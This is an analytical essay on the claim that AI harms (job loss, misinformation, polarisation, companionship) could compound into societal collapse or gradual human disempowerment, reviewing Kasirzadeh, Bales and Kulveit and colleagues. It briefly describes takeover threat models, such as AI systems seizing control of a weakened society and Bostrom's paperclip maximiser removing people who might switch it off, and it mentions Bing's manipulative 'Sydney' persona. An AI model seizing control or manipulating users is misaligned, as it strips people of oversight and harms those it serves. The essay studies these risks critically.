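# AI-driven job loss, misinformation and AI companions as a combined route to societal collapse

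## What the argument claims

Some writers claim that several problems linked to artificial intelligence could together lead to societal collapse. Employers replace workers with software, fabricated and unreliable material crowds the places where people look for news, politics grows more bitter, and some people turn to chatbots instead of friends or partners. Economists, media scholars, political scientists and psychologists already study these problems separately. The collapse argument holds that they weaken the same courts, newspapers, schools, tax offices and health services, and that each makes the others worse. A society weakened in this way could then fall apart under a shock it would once have survived. Unlike the best-known argument for an AI catastrophe, this one does not depend on a system that escapes human control and acts against people.

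Scholars often discuss the harms that this argument combines. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) selected 86 of 1,781 documents and sorted the society-wide risks they found into 13 categories. Four are close to this argument: economic disruption, large-scale influence on information, the erosion of democracy and public trust, and possibly irreversible changes to social norms and relationships. Uuk and colleagues also observe that such risks tend to build up gradually. They described the literature without judging how plausible any of the risks is, so their review shows only that scholars discuss these harms.

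### The argument in four steps

Versions differ in emphasis, but most of them share this structure:

1. AI causes harm through four channels. A channel is a route from AI to harm, and the four are job loss, degraded information, political division and AI companionship, which means the use of chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support.
2. The harms feed one another. A laid-off worker may become readier to believe a false story about who is to blame, and a public that cannot agree on the facts finds it harder to agree on help for the laid-off. The name for this is compounding: the harms together exceed the sum of what each would have done alone.
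3. Institutions weaken faster than they recover. An institution is a lasting set of roles and rules that people rely on, such as the courts, the press, public health services or the tax system.
4. A trigger then causes collapse. The trigger is an event, perhaps a financial crash, an epidemic or a cyberattack, that tips an already weakened society over.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls a sequence much like this one the accumulative hypothesis, to distinguish it from a sudden AI takeover.

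Each step needs its own kind of evidence. Step 1 contains four separate claims, and a reader can accept one and reject another. Step 2 involves twelve possible links, because each of the four harms could worsen the other three. A feedback loop exists only where some of those links form a closed path. For example, if job loss makes politics more bitter but bitter politics has no effect on jobs, those two harms don't form a loop.

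Step 3 compares how fast institutions are damaged with how fast they recover. Institutions are always losing something, as when judges retire, newspapers close, or trust in a health agency falls after a blunder. They also recruit, reform and win trust back. Evidence that AI damages an institution addresses only half of this comparison, and the rate of repair is harder to observe.

Step 4 is easy to imagine but hard to test. Recessions, epidemics and blackouts happen with or without AI, so there will always be some trigger. A defender of the argument has to explain why a society that withstood earlier shocks would not withstand this one.

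Any such explanation has to account for brakes, which are responses that weaken a feedback loop. Examples include unemployment benefits, new jobs, regulation, and public scepticism about what people read online.

### Harm, collapse and existential catastrophe

Discussions of AI and society often fail to distinguish three conclusions of very different strength. The weakest is that AI will do serious harm, such as years of unemployment for a generation of graduates, an election swung by a forged recording, or a rise in suicides among isolated people. None of these would by itself end a society. In 1933 roughly a quarter of the United States labour force was out of work, but the country still ran its courts, collected taxes and, in 1934, held elections.

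Societal collapse is a rapid and lasting loss of a society's ability to provide order, food, health care and other essentials. This definition excludes a blackout that closes hospitals for a week, because the loss is temporary, and a country's gradual impoverishment over a century. It also excludes severe, widespread harm if the society can still provide the essentials.

Existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, is a stronger claim than societal collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats collapse and extinction as separate claims that need separate evidence, because one country can collapse while its neighbours carry on, and people who live through a collapse can rebuild.

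If all four steps hold, they lead to societal collapse. An argument for existential catastrophe needs a fifth step, in which the collapse reaches every society, or nearly every one, and the survivors can never rebuild. Statistics on lost jobs or false news stories don't support that step. Readers who find it implausible don't thereby have a reason to dismiss the first step.

### How much linked harms compound

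The argument depends heavily on step 2. Rich societies have lived with unemployment, bad newspapers, bitter politics and loneliness before, sometimes all at once, so these problems would have to do more damage in combination than they did then. A small model helps to show how much more.

Suppose that AI causes a harm of size *d* in one channel and that the harm travels round a loop. Job loss embitters politics, bitter politics degrades the information people get, and bad information leads to poor economic decisions that cost more jobs. Each link passes on a fraction of what reaches it. The loop gain, *g*, is the share of the original harm that returns as new harm after one full trip, and it equals the three fractions multiplied together. The returning harm then goes round again and brings back a share *g* of itself, and so on. The total is

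*d* + *gd* + *g*²*d* + *g*³*d* + … = *d* / (1 − *g*)

as long as *g* is below 1. At 1 or more, each trip brings back at least as much harm as the trip before, the sum has no limit, and the harm grows until something stops it.

If each link passes on half of the effect, 100 units of job loss produce 50 units of political division, 25 of degraded information and 12.5 of further job loss. The loop gain is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so an initial job loss of *d* grows to a total of *d*/(1 − 0.125), or about 1.14*d*. If each link passes on 90%, the gain is 0.729 and the total is about 3.7*d*.

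| Strength of the three links | Loop gain | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.081 | 1.09*d* |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.14*d* |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.45 | 0.365 | 1.57*d* |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.729 | 3.69*d* |
| 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 | 0.913 | 11.5*d* |

The harms and the links between them can all be real even if the loop adds only 14% to the damage, as it does when each of the three links is one half. Links of that size would be noticeable. If half of the harm from mass layoffs reappeared as political division, researchers would have little trouble detecting it. But the loop's gain is the product of its links, so one weak link can keep the added damage small even when the others are strong. A brake that only halves one of three links of 0.9 reduces the total from 3.7*d* to 1.6*d*. When the gain is near 1, small increases in the links have large effects, and strengthening each link from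 0.9 to 0.97 roughly triples the total.

These totals count only the harm in the channel where the loop began. Political division and bad information also do damage of their own, and would do so even if none of it fed back into the job market. That feedback multiplies the harm in every channel by the same factor, 1/(1 − *g*). The strength of any single link depends on the scales used to measure harms such as layoffs and political bitterness, but the loop gain *g* does not, because the harm starts and finishes as job loss and the other units cancel.

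The model is linear, so doubling a harm always doubles its effect. In practice, damage can jump once a harm passes a threshold. A hospital that loses a tenth of its nurses may cope, while one that loses a third closes wards. Damage can also level off, since a person who has already stopped believing the news cannot stop again. The model also has only one loop, whereas four channels allow many, and loops that share a channel reinforce each other. Two loops with a gain of 0.4 each would separately raise a harm to about 1.7*d*. If they share only the channel where the harm starts, together they raise it to 5*d*.

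The model also leaves out responses that would dampen the feedback. Its links keep the same strength however bad things get, whereas governments may extend benefits and readers may grow wary. Adding the extra loops would make the outcome worse than the model suggests, while adding these responses would make it better, and it is unclear which omission has the larger effect. The 0.5 and the 0.9 are illustrations, and there are still no estimates to replace them. Kasirzadeh names building dynamic models of such feedback as a major open challenge.

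### Present use and the choice of cases

How strong the links from AI can be depends partly on how much people use it in ordinary life. By late 2026 its use was wide but, for most people, shallow. OpenAI told reporters on 2 December that its chatbot ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying ones, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026); both are the company's own counts. In May, 45.2% of employed US adults used generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) for work, and it accounted for 6.3% of all working hours, according to a national tracking survey reported in Nordqvist's *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (2026). By August that share had fallen to 5.3%, a little over two hours in a 40-hour week, according to Exame's *Quanto do seu dia já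 passa por IA?* (2026). Exame also reports an August Gallup poll in which 32% of employees used AI at least a few times a week and 16% used it daily. Pew Research Center's *The Gender Gap in AI* (2026) found that 49% of US adults used chatbots for any purpose, including work, in February, up from 33% in 2024. Only 4% of men and 4% of women used them for companionship, though 4% of American adults is still roughly ten million people. By comparison, 34% of adults used them for health questions, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), and 8% used them for election information a few weeks before the midterm vote, according to Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026).

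Nine cases of two kinds bear on the argument. Four are texts that state all or a large part of it: Kasirzadeh's scenario, a paper on institutions that gradually stop needing people, a fictional account of a financial crisis in 2028, and a law paper on courts, universities and the press. A scenario can show which causal links its writer relies on, so that a reader can look for evidence on them, but it cannot show that its events will happen.

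The other five supply such evidence. Three concern AI directly, one for each channel: the employment of young workers in jobs that AI can partly do, AI-made material in elections from 2024 to 2026, and the time people spend with companion chatbots. The remaining two involve almost no AI. They are the competition from Chinese imports that closed factories in many American manufacturing towns, and the widespread distrust of health authorities during the Covid-19 pandemic. They are included because the effects of AI are only a few years old, and slow damage of the kind in step 3 may take a decade or more to appear. The effects of the imports and the pandemic have had longer to appear, and researchers have studied both closely. The comparison is imperfect, since software does not spread through an economy as imports do. People also remember both cases because the damage was large, so choosing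 them favours the argument. If a link looks weak even in these cases, that is some reason to doubt it.

Two questions apply to every case. The first is which link in the argument it supports. A finding that AI reduces jobs for young people supports a link from AI to harm, but it leaves open whether the lost jobs embitter politics, whether bitter politics weakens an institution, and whether a weakened institution fails under a shock. The second is what limited the damage where it stopped short of collapse. Whatever limited it in an earlier crisis may depend on the institutions that AI is supposed to weaken. Unemployment benefits depend on tax revenue, much of which comes from wages. Regulation depends on a legislature that can still pass laws, and public scepticism helps only while people still trust some source.

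## Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario

Working at the University of Edinburgh and the Alan Turing Institute, Kasirzadeh wrote the fullest philosophical statement of the collapse argument. She was responding to a division among people who worry about AI. Some study present harms such as biased decisions, fabricated news and lost privacy, while others study existential risk, usually from a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. In a 2023 interview, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said his worries differed from those of the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru, which he said were not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks this division is a mistake because enough ordinary harms, left to build up, could also cause an existential catastrophe.

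### Two routes to catastrophe

Most writing on existential risk from AI assumes what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, that the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, caused by a superintelligence, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The standard example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary system whose only goal is to make paper clips. It would get rid of people because they might switch it off and their bodies contain atoms it could use. The philosopher Toby Ord defines a catastrophe as decisive, so a series of separate misfortunes doesn't count, however much damage they do in total.

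Ord's definition leaves out the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions over a long period wear away society's capacity to absorb shocks. A trigger, which Kasirzadeh calls a stressor event, then causes an irreversible collapse. This would be an existential catastrophe, though she also allows a weaker reading in which the outcome is "catastrophic" but not existential.

Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, where no single emission matters much, and to the build-up of nuclear weapons. Neither comparison fits closely. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the air and stays there for centuries, whereas a lost job and a false news story add up only if one affects the other, and people repair institutions in the meantime. The nuclear build-up reversed as governments agreed to cuts and the Cold War ended, and the world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s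 to roughly 12,000 today.

Kasirzadeh divides the accumulative route into four stages. In the first, perturbation, many separate AI systems each cause local problems. These problems then spread through networks along particular connections, such as from trading software to banks. In the third stage, the cascade, disruptions from different sources meet and amplify one another. The last stage is the catastrophic transition, when society has lost so much of its ability to correct itself that a new disruption is more likely to make things worse than to prompt a repair.

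The argument depends most on this last stage. Many systems have checks that restore balance, as when predators starve after eating too much of their prey. In the decisive story, no such check stops a superintelligence. In the accumulative story, the checks exist at the start but then fail, so the gain in the loop-gain model rises as the damage mounts. This is a definite claim that could be true or false, but Kasirzadeh doesn't say how much damage would make the checks fail. She often refers to critical thresholds and lists considerations for setting them, such as historical precedents and expert judgement, but leaves their values to other work.

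### The world of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates her argument with a scenario called the "perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. She first set it in 2035 and moved it to 2040 when she revised the paper.

The scenario starts with AI-driven manipulation. In the 2035 version, people can hardly tell fabricated recordings from real ones, and propagandists tailor messages to individual readers to swing elections or stir up unrest. Criminals break into household devices such as fridges and smart mirrors, steal identities, and link the devices into networks that can attack power grids and communications. Small laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.

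Meanwhile governments, including democracies, use AI to watch their citizens in the name of national security. People begin to censor themselves and lose trust in the press and public bodies. Kasirzadeh has real precedents for the surveillance, including the hacking of opposition politicians' phones in Greece and the use of Pegasus spyware against Polish activists. Her evidence for the self-censorship is weaker. She says a 2024 study by Murray and colleagues found a direct correlation between self-censorship and AI surveillance across multiple societies, but the study was qualitative research in Uganda and Zimbabwe and could not establish such a correlation.

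In the scenario, nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs have gone by 2040. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, might have helped, but companies resist the taxes that would fund it and politicians fail to push it through. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc with separate technologies, and automated trading makes markets more volatile. The failed basic income is the most interesting step in the scenario because it explains how a harm could prevent its own remedy. AI concentrates wealth, and the wealthy then block the tax that would help the unemployed. Kasirzadeh offers little support for this step, though. There she cites a 2016 essay by the Danish politician Ida Auken, which is itself an imagined picture of life in 2030.

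Rights infringement follows from the surveillance. Breaches of privacy become routine, and AI systems single people out for suspicion without explanation.

The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack that hits power grids on three continents at once and leaves billions of people without electricity. Economies crash, the already unstable financial markets collapse, and people riot. Years of fabricated news have deepened social divisions, which makes it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail. Governments are too absorbed in their own emergencies to coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and the scenario ends with irreversible collapse as a real possibility.

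### What the cyberattack does without the rest

One way to find out which harms matter to this ending is to take them away one at a time.

| Harm | Its part once the grids fail | The story without it |
|---|---|---|
| Security threats | Make the attack possible | No blackout, so no collapse as told |
| Manipulation and lost trust | Deepen divisions and slow the recovery | Same blackout and crash, with a better chance of restoring order |
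| Financial instability | Helps turn the blackout into a market collapse | Same blackout, probably a smaller crash |
| Mass job loss | No separate effect described | Much the same events |
| Rights infringement | No separate effect described | Much the same events |

Most of the damage comes from the attack, which results from weak digital security rather than any of the four channels. AI companionship is one of those channels, but it plays no part in the scenario beyond Kasirzadeh's mention of "social companions".

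Her revision of the paper supports the same conclusion. In the 2035 version, economic destabilisation meant misleading financial products and automated trading, without mass unemployment. The 2040 version adds the loss of nearly 40% of jobs, yet the collapse still begins with the same attack, described in the same words. If job loss on that scale can be added without changing the ending, the scenario gives little reason to think that job loss leads to collapse.

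Kasirzadeh could answer that the attack is only the trigger and that a healthier society would have survived it. That may be true, but it is hard to judge with a trigger this large, because the failure of grids on three continents would be a disaster even for a society with full employment and a trusted press. A fairer test would use a shock that societies have already survived, such as the August 2003 blackout. It cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and most of them had power again within a couple of days. If a blackout of that size brought down the society of 2040, the earlier harms would have to be the explanation. The outcome also depends heavily on how long the power stays off, which the scenario doesn't specify.

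The grid's defenders would also have access to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists defensive uses such as spotting unusual network activity, classifying malicious software and blocking fraudulent emails. According to the same report, measures that make one part of society more resilient can strengthen others, so compounding can also work in society's favour. The 2040 scenario does not include this effect.

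### Whether the collapse would be permanent

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has carried on. She replies that no earlier civilisation was as tightly connected as the modern world, citing Covid-19, which began in one region and quickly became a global emergency that disrupted trade, work and daily life.

Covid-19 shows that a shock can spread fast, but not that the damage would be irreversible. If anything, it suggests the reverse. Research and supplies moved through the same connections as the virus, health services were giving vaccines within a year of its discovery, and world output was above its 2019 level by 2021.

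A better version of Kasirzadeh's reply is that if every society collapsed together, nobody outside would be left to help. When the western Roman Empire fell, by contrast, people elsewhere went on farming, trading and copying books, and western Europe later drew on what they had kept. This reply would explain how a collapse might reach everyone, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. For that, she would need a further reason, such as the loss of essential knowledge or a shortage of easily mined fuel.

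Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a financial collapse, a regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically end humanity, because people live in many places and in different conditions. They say that anyone who claims otherwise has to show why intervention, adaptation and recovery would each fail. They define recovery as restoring the capacity for a viable human future, even if today's institutions do not return. The 2040 scenario does not show that all three would fail, so it supports at most a societal collapse in many countries at once.

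### Harms that weaken the response

Adam Bales of the University of Oxford makes a related argument in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), using more general mechanisms and no specific disaster scenario. He regards his paper and Kasirzadeh's as complementary. A polycrisis is a set of interacting crises, and a threat model is a systematic study of how one particular mechanism could lead to catastrophe. Bales compares this to NASA studying how a space mission might fail, which doesn't require proving that it will.

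Kasirzadeh's argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that power remains spread among many people, companies and governments, so no single actor can defy all the rest. The second is that change is fast, but people can still cope with it, at least with the help of AI tools. The third is that AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals on their own, become common without becoming insatiable like the paper-clip maker. The politics of this future therefore resemble today's, but AI is much more capable and far more widely used.

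On that basis he makes three claims, which he labels HARMS, INTERACTION and CATASTROPHE. The first is that AI will cause several distinct harms, including cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, lower wages or unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. His list again omits AI companionship. The second claim is that these harms together will be much worse than the sum of their separate effects. The third is that their combined effect could destroy humanity's long-term potential.

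INTERACTION is the most useful part. Bales could have traced links between pairs of harms, as the four-step argument does. Instead he argues that several of them weaken the same thing, society's capacity to deal with problems, and that every other harm then grows because less stands in its way. He describes four ways this could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality could break the social contract. Here he draws on Peter Turchin, and on Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. In their accounts, inequality leads more people to seek elite status than can obtain it, and those who are shut out try to overthrow the existing elite, with support from a resentful public. The conflict weakens the state.
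- Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and attention. At the peaks of the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, British health services had little capacity to spare.
- Elites could fail to act. People who can afford private hospitals and gated communities notice less of the harm and have less reason to stop it, although they hold much of the power to do so.
- Disinformation and rapid change could leave people unable to agree on what the problem is.

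This argument needs fewer links than the four-step one, since Bales has to show only that some harms weaken the general response and that a weaker response lets the others grow. His evidence for the four mechanisms is uneven. The example of a health service filling up in 2020 shows capacity running out temporarily, not being lost. Elite inaction seems most convincing for slow harms that fall on poor people. It seems least convincing for the disasters in Kasirzadeh's scenario, because the rich own most of the shares that lose value in a crash and depend on electricity like everyone else.

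Bales also grants in his notes that interactions can reduce harm. He says a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation, and that AI might make governments more capable and help to detect disinformation. He sets these possibilities aside to examine the cases that go badly. That is reasonable for a threat model, but it leaves open whether the harms would compound on balance once responses to them are included.

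He explains better than Kasirzadeh why a catastrophe would be permanent. In each of his three main routes to catastrophe, whoever or whatever ends up in control can prevent people from recovering. In the first, a few people, companies or states use AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons to take power and keep it. In the second, competition pushes institutions to hand more and more decisions to AI, until people can no longer take them back. In the third, AI systems seize control of a society too weakened to resist them.

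The weakness of this solution is that none of the three routes really describes societal collapse. A surveillance state, for example, may still have working electricity and hospitals. Bales also has to drop his initial assumptions, as he acknowledges, and the last route relies on an AI takeover, which the collapse argument was supposed to avoid. He mentions the possibility closest to Kasirzadeh's, that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to a pandemic or a nuclear war, only in a footnote.

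### Testing the hypothesis

Other writers have tended to adopt the accumulative hypothesis without testing it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classifies mass unemployment and the erosion of people's ability to know what is true as accumulative risks. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) goes further, arguing that declining shared prosperity and impaired learning could feed political polarisation and are likely to cascade towards catastrophe. It draws a parallel with the industrial revolution, but that comparison helps the critics at least as much, because the countries that industrialised first went through decades of hardship and unrest and came out richer, with stronger states.

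Kasirzadeh anticipates the complaint that nobody could track or predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. She replies that complexity is an advantage because the world is complex, and that regulators could watch for early signs of instability. She proposes a network of bodies, each responsible for one sector, that share data as financial regulators do to detect threats to the whole system. The proposal is sensible, but it doesn't answer the complaint. Regulators would need to know what to measure and which readings should cause alarm, but she leaves those thresholds open. Without them, the hypothesis fits a calm decade as well as a turbulent one. Each further step the scenario requires also makes it less probable.

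Slow harm is also hard to trace to its cause. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) discuss this problem for repeated chatbot use in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, and so come closer than Kasirzadeh to the companionship channel. They imagine someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and harmless, but over many sessions the answers may make any other view of the quarrel harder to consider. They offer this as an illustration, not as evidence that it happens. They point out that if a user becomes more isolated, the chatbot may have contributed, the user may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both. They argue, fairly, that this difficulty does not rule out the risk, but it is not evidence for the risk either.

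Kasirzadeh suggests using computer simulation to make progress, and modellers have begun to simulate individual links in the scenario. In *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem* (2026), simulated people draw on a shared stock of trust. What each person pays attention to raises or lowers the stock, and its level changes how much effort everyone needs to engage with credible information. Depending on the settings, trust collapses, trust recovers or the population polarises. Trust and polarisation respond to different settings, so in this model one can worsen without the other, which counts against the idea that such harms always occur together.

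A second model, in *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026), follows an AI system that learns from public discussion it has influenced. Under some conditions society absorbs the system's errors, and under others the errors reinforce themselves until the information people share breaks down. The model in *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (2026) links public trust in government decisions made with AI to the intensity of controversy about those decisions. It represents only perceptions, so it can't distinguish a public that has lost trust for good reason from one that has been misled.

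All three models contain the type of feedback Kasirzadeh describes. In the first two, it can lead to either collapse or a much milder outcome, depending on parameter values that would have to be measured. None of the models includes job loss, power grids or war, so they cover only parts of the 2040 scenario.

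## Gradual disempowerment: institutions that no longer need people

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with institutions breaking down. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry instead about institutions that keep working, perhaps better than before, but stop serving people. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government through many small, individually sensible decisions to let machines do the work. This could happen without any AI system seizing power or even misbehaving. Jan Kulveit works at Charles University in Prague, and his five co-authors include the AI researchers David Krueger and David Duvenaud.

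### The dependence premise

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people because they have depended on them. An economy needs workers to make things and customers to buy them. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of national output, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of it for over a century. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and it needs most citizens to obey the law without constant force. Even an ideology needs people to believe it and pass it on, so one that ruins its followers tends to disappear. People also control institutions deliberately, through votes, strikes and boycotts. Kulveit and colleagues think the unplanned influence that comes from being needed may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

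Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who heads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, made the same case in September 2026 in *These Parchment Barriers*. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police who would follow orders, and taxes from people willing to pay. Autonomous weapons and revenue from data centres could end their dependence on both.

The closest real test is the rentier state, a country whose government is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue and so depends less on taxing its people. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) overstates the parallel by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries whose citizens receive free schooling and health care but have little say in how they are governed, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Norway is evidence against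 their argument, because it had elections and independent courts before it found oil and has kept both. It is only a partial test, though, since Norway still needs its people as workers and taxpayers.

Being needed has not always helped people either. When the Black Death made labour scarce, peasants in much of western Europe won better terms, but in the following centuries lords in eastern Europe tied theirs to the land. A ruler who needs people can bargain with them or coerce them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have committed terrible abuses while depending on people. They argue only that dependence limited the abuse, which is easier to defend than a claim that it prevented abuse.

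### The six claims

The full argument has six claims, in this order:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways: deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and without trying, because the systems run on human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
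4. Where the systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can worsen the others.
6. If several systems drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, and may eventually be unable to feed themselves. Kulveit and colleagues call this an existential catastrophe.

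Most readers could accept the first two claims without worrying about AI. The third depends on how far the need for people falls. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to know what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues follow the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in arguing that AI could eventually do both. They also present a simplified model in which wages rise during the early years of automation and then collapse before machines can do every task. If that is right, wage growth over the next few years would be no reassurance, but it wouldn't settle the question either, because sceptics also expect wages to rise.

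### From staff cuts to political power

Suppose, to illustrate the fifth claim, that an insurer replaces half of its claims handlers with AI. The software works all night, costs little to copy, and requires no minimum wage or pension contributions, so rival insurers have to do the same or charge more. Young people see the job disappearing and stop training for it. Skilled handlers become scarce, which gives firms another reason to use AI.

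Money that once went to wages now goes to the insurer's owners and suppliers. The remaining staff have little power to strike, and a boycott by former staff would hardly matter because they have less to spend. The industry uses part of its gains to lobby, fund campaigns and advertise. Kulveit and colleagues note that companies investing heavily in AI already own most of the largest social media sites. If the lobbying defeats a rule that a person must review every refused claim, and customers get used to dealing with machines, the insurer can replace the other half of its staff, which increases its profits and influence again.

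In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website, Ball argues that if human involvement only slows a company down, even its managers and owners have a strong incentive to "take their hands off the wheel".

The economy, culture and the state can each influence the other two. Kulveit and colleagues stress that these six links are neutral and can spread harm as easily as correct it. One of their examples is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape both laws and attitudes. The industry delayed regulation but eventually lost. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and only around a tenth do now. Doctors, voters, juries and state governments brought about the decline. Kulveit and colleagues expect such people to have less leverage in an automated society, but that expectation follows from the dependence premise and is not further evidence for it.

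### Companions and culture

Unlike Kasirzadeh and Bales, Kulveit and colleagues give AI companionship a definite role. They treat companions as competitors to human company, much as AI workers compete with human staff. Few people have a friend, mentor or therapist with unlimited patience and affection, but a chatbot can imitate one at any hour. Writing in the Guardian in May 2025, Duvenaud imagined an assistant that tactfully helps its user rehearse difficult conversations with relatives, while human contact comes to feel rougher and more tiring by comparison, according to in.gr's *Απειλεί η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη την ανθρώπινη υπεροχή;* (2025).

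People get much of their taste, news and opinions from those they spend time with. If they spend some of that time with AI systems instead, and AI systems also make and select most of what they watch and read, they have less control over how their culture changes. An ideology that harms its believers could then last longer, because machines could keep spreading it after the believers had given it up or died. Kulveit and colleagues concede that a culture full of AI companions is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they worry that people would be less able to correct it if it went wrong.

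Their only real-life example is small. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations and newspapers wrote about them, so the character entered the text that companies used to train later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' systems. The pattern survived partly inside AI models, though it first spread because people found it fascinating.

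*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that the spiral starts with culture. In its account, distorted values produce bad politics, bad politics produces weak regulation, and weak regulation speeds the adoption of AI, which distorts values further. As evidence, it claims that social media algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, citing a single publication from 2014. In later experiments, researchers changed the Facebook and Instagram feeds of thousands of Americans for three months around the 2020 election and found little effect on their political attitudes. Three months is a short time for cultural change, but the claim still needs better support.

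### Influence lost without a collapse

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer, crime may fall and public services may improve, but people's share of economic and political influence shrinks. They compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal within the modern state. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich.

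| | Societal collapse | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic output | Falls sharply | Grows | Grows, mostly for machines' use |
| Food, health care, order | Fail quickly | Continue, perhaps improve | Slip out of many people's reach |
| People's influence | Survives in local groups | Shrinks | Disappears |
| Way back | Rebuild institutions | Take decisions back in time | Hard to identify |

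Whether people's loss of influence could lead to extinction depends largely on prices. Suppose output grows a hundredfold while people's share of it falls from nearly all to 1%. If prices stay the same, people can still buy about as much as before. But if machines compete for land and energy and push up the price of basics tenfold, a household that used to spend half its income on basics would need 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5 times its income to live as it did. Kulveit and colleagues expect pressure of this kind, but they don't estimate how strong it would be.

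Relative disempowerment is clearly milder than collapse for the people who live through it, since nobody goes without food or medicine. It could still be worse in the long run if it were permanent. Survivors of a collapse can organise and rebuild, but citizens of a state with automated industry and police could not threaten it with a strike or mutiny. This is a better reason to expect permanence than anything in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but it requires governments almost everywhere to automate to that degree. Sienicki and Sienicki set the same condition in their definition of permanent disempowerment, which requires both the loss of meaningful influence and the lasting absence of any realistic way to restore it.

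People also disagree about how much human influence matters. In an October 2026 column described in Fakti.bg's *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати* (2026), the journalist Ezra Klein considered a bargain in which people receive cheap energy, new medicines and generous incomes in return for their leading role in production, science and government. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, described such a jobless future as a utopia he believed in. *The AI Risk Spectrum* counts loss of purpose among safe, comfortable people as a risk in its own right. Someone who cares mainly about health and comfort could reasonably take the bargain, but a person who values self-government could reasonably think it worse than a collapse from which people recover.

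### Objections and replies

*How to Count AIs* (2026) sets out the objection that people will keep the legal power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and a government that didn't need its citizens would lose little by ignoring them. But most pensioners no longer work or fight, and rich democracies still spend heavily on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues could point out that workers pay for those pensions and expect to draw pensions themselves. Still, the case suggests that votes have some power of their own.

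**Owners are still people.** Kulveit and colleagues argue that human owners could still lose control, because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for them to supervise, and some systems might in effect own themselves. They also cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who notes that England's landed aristocracy lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite a strong starting position. But the aristocrats lost to other people, over generations, and many stayed rich. If today's owners did keep control, a small, wealthy group would rule. That would be bad for everyone else, but humanity would not have lost control of its future to machines.

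**States can tax AI profits.** *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) surveys policies for every stage up to an economy in which AI does all essential production, research and decision-making. Kulveit and colleagues think redistribution would move the problem without solving it. Governments that depend on taxes from citizens need those citizens to be productive and cooperative. A government that lived on AI profits and paid everyone an income would have leverage over them. Unlike the loss of tax receipts in a recession, this would be a problem even if the government had plenty of money. *Token Taxes* agrees and argues for passing such a tax early, before governments lose the incentive.

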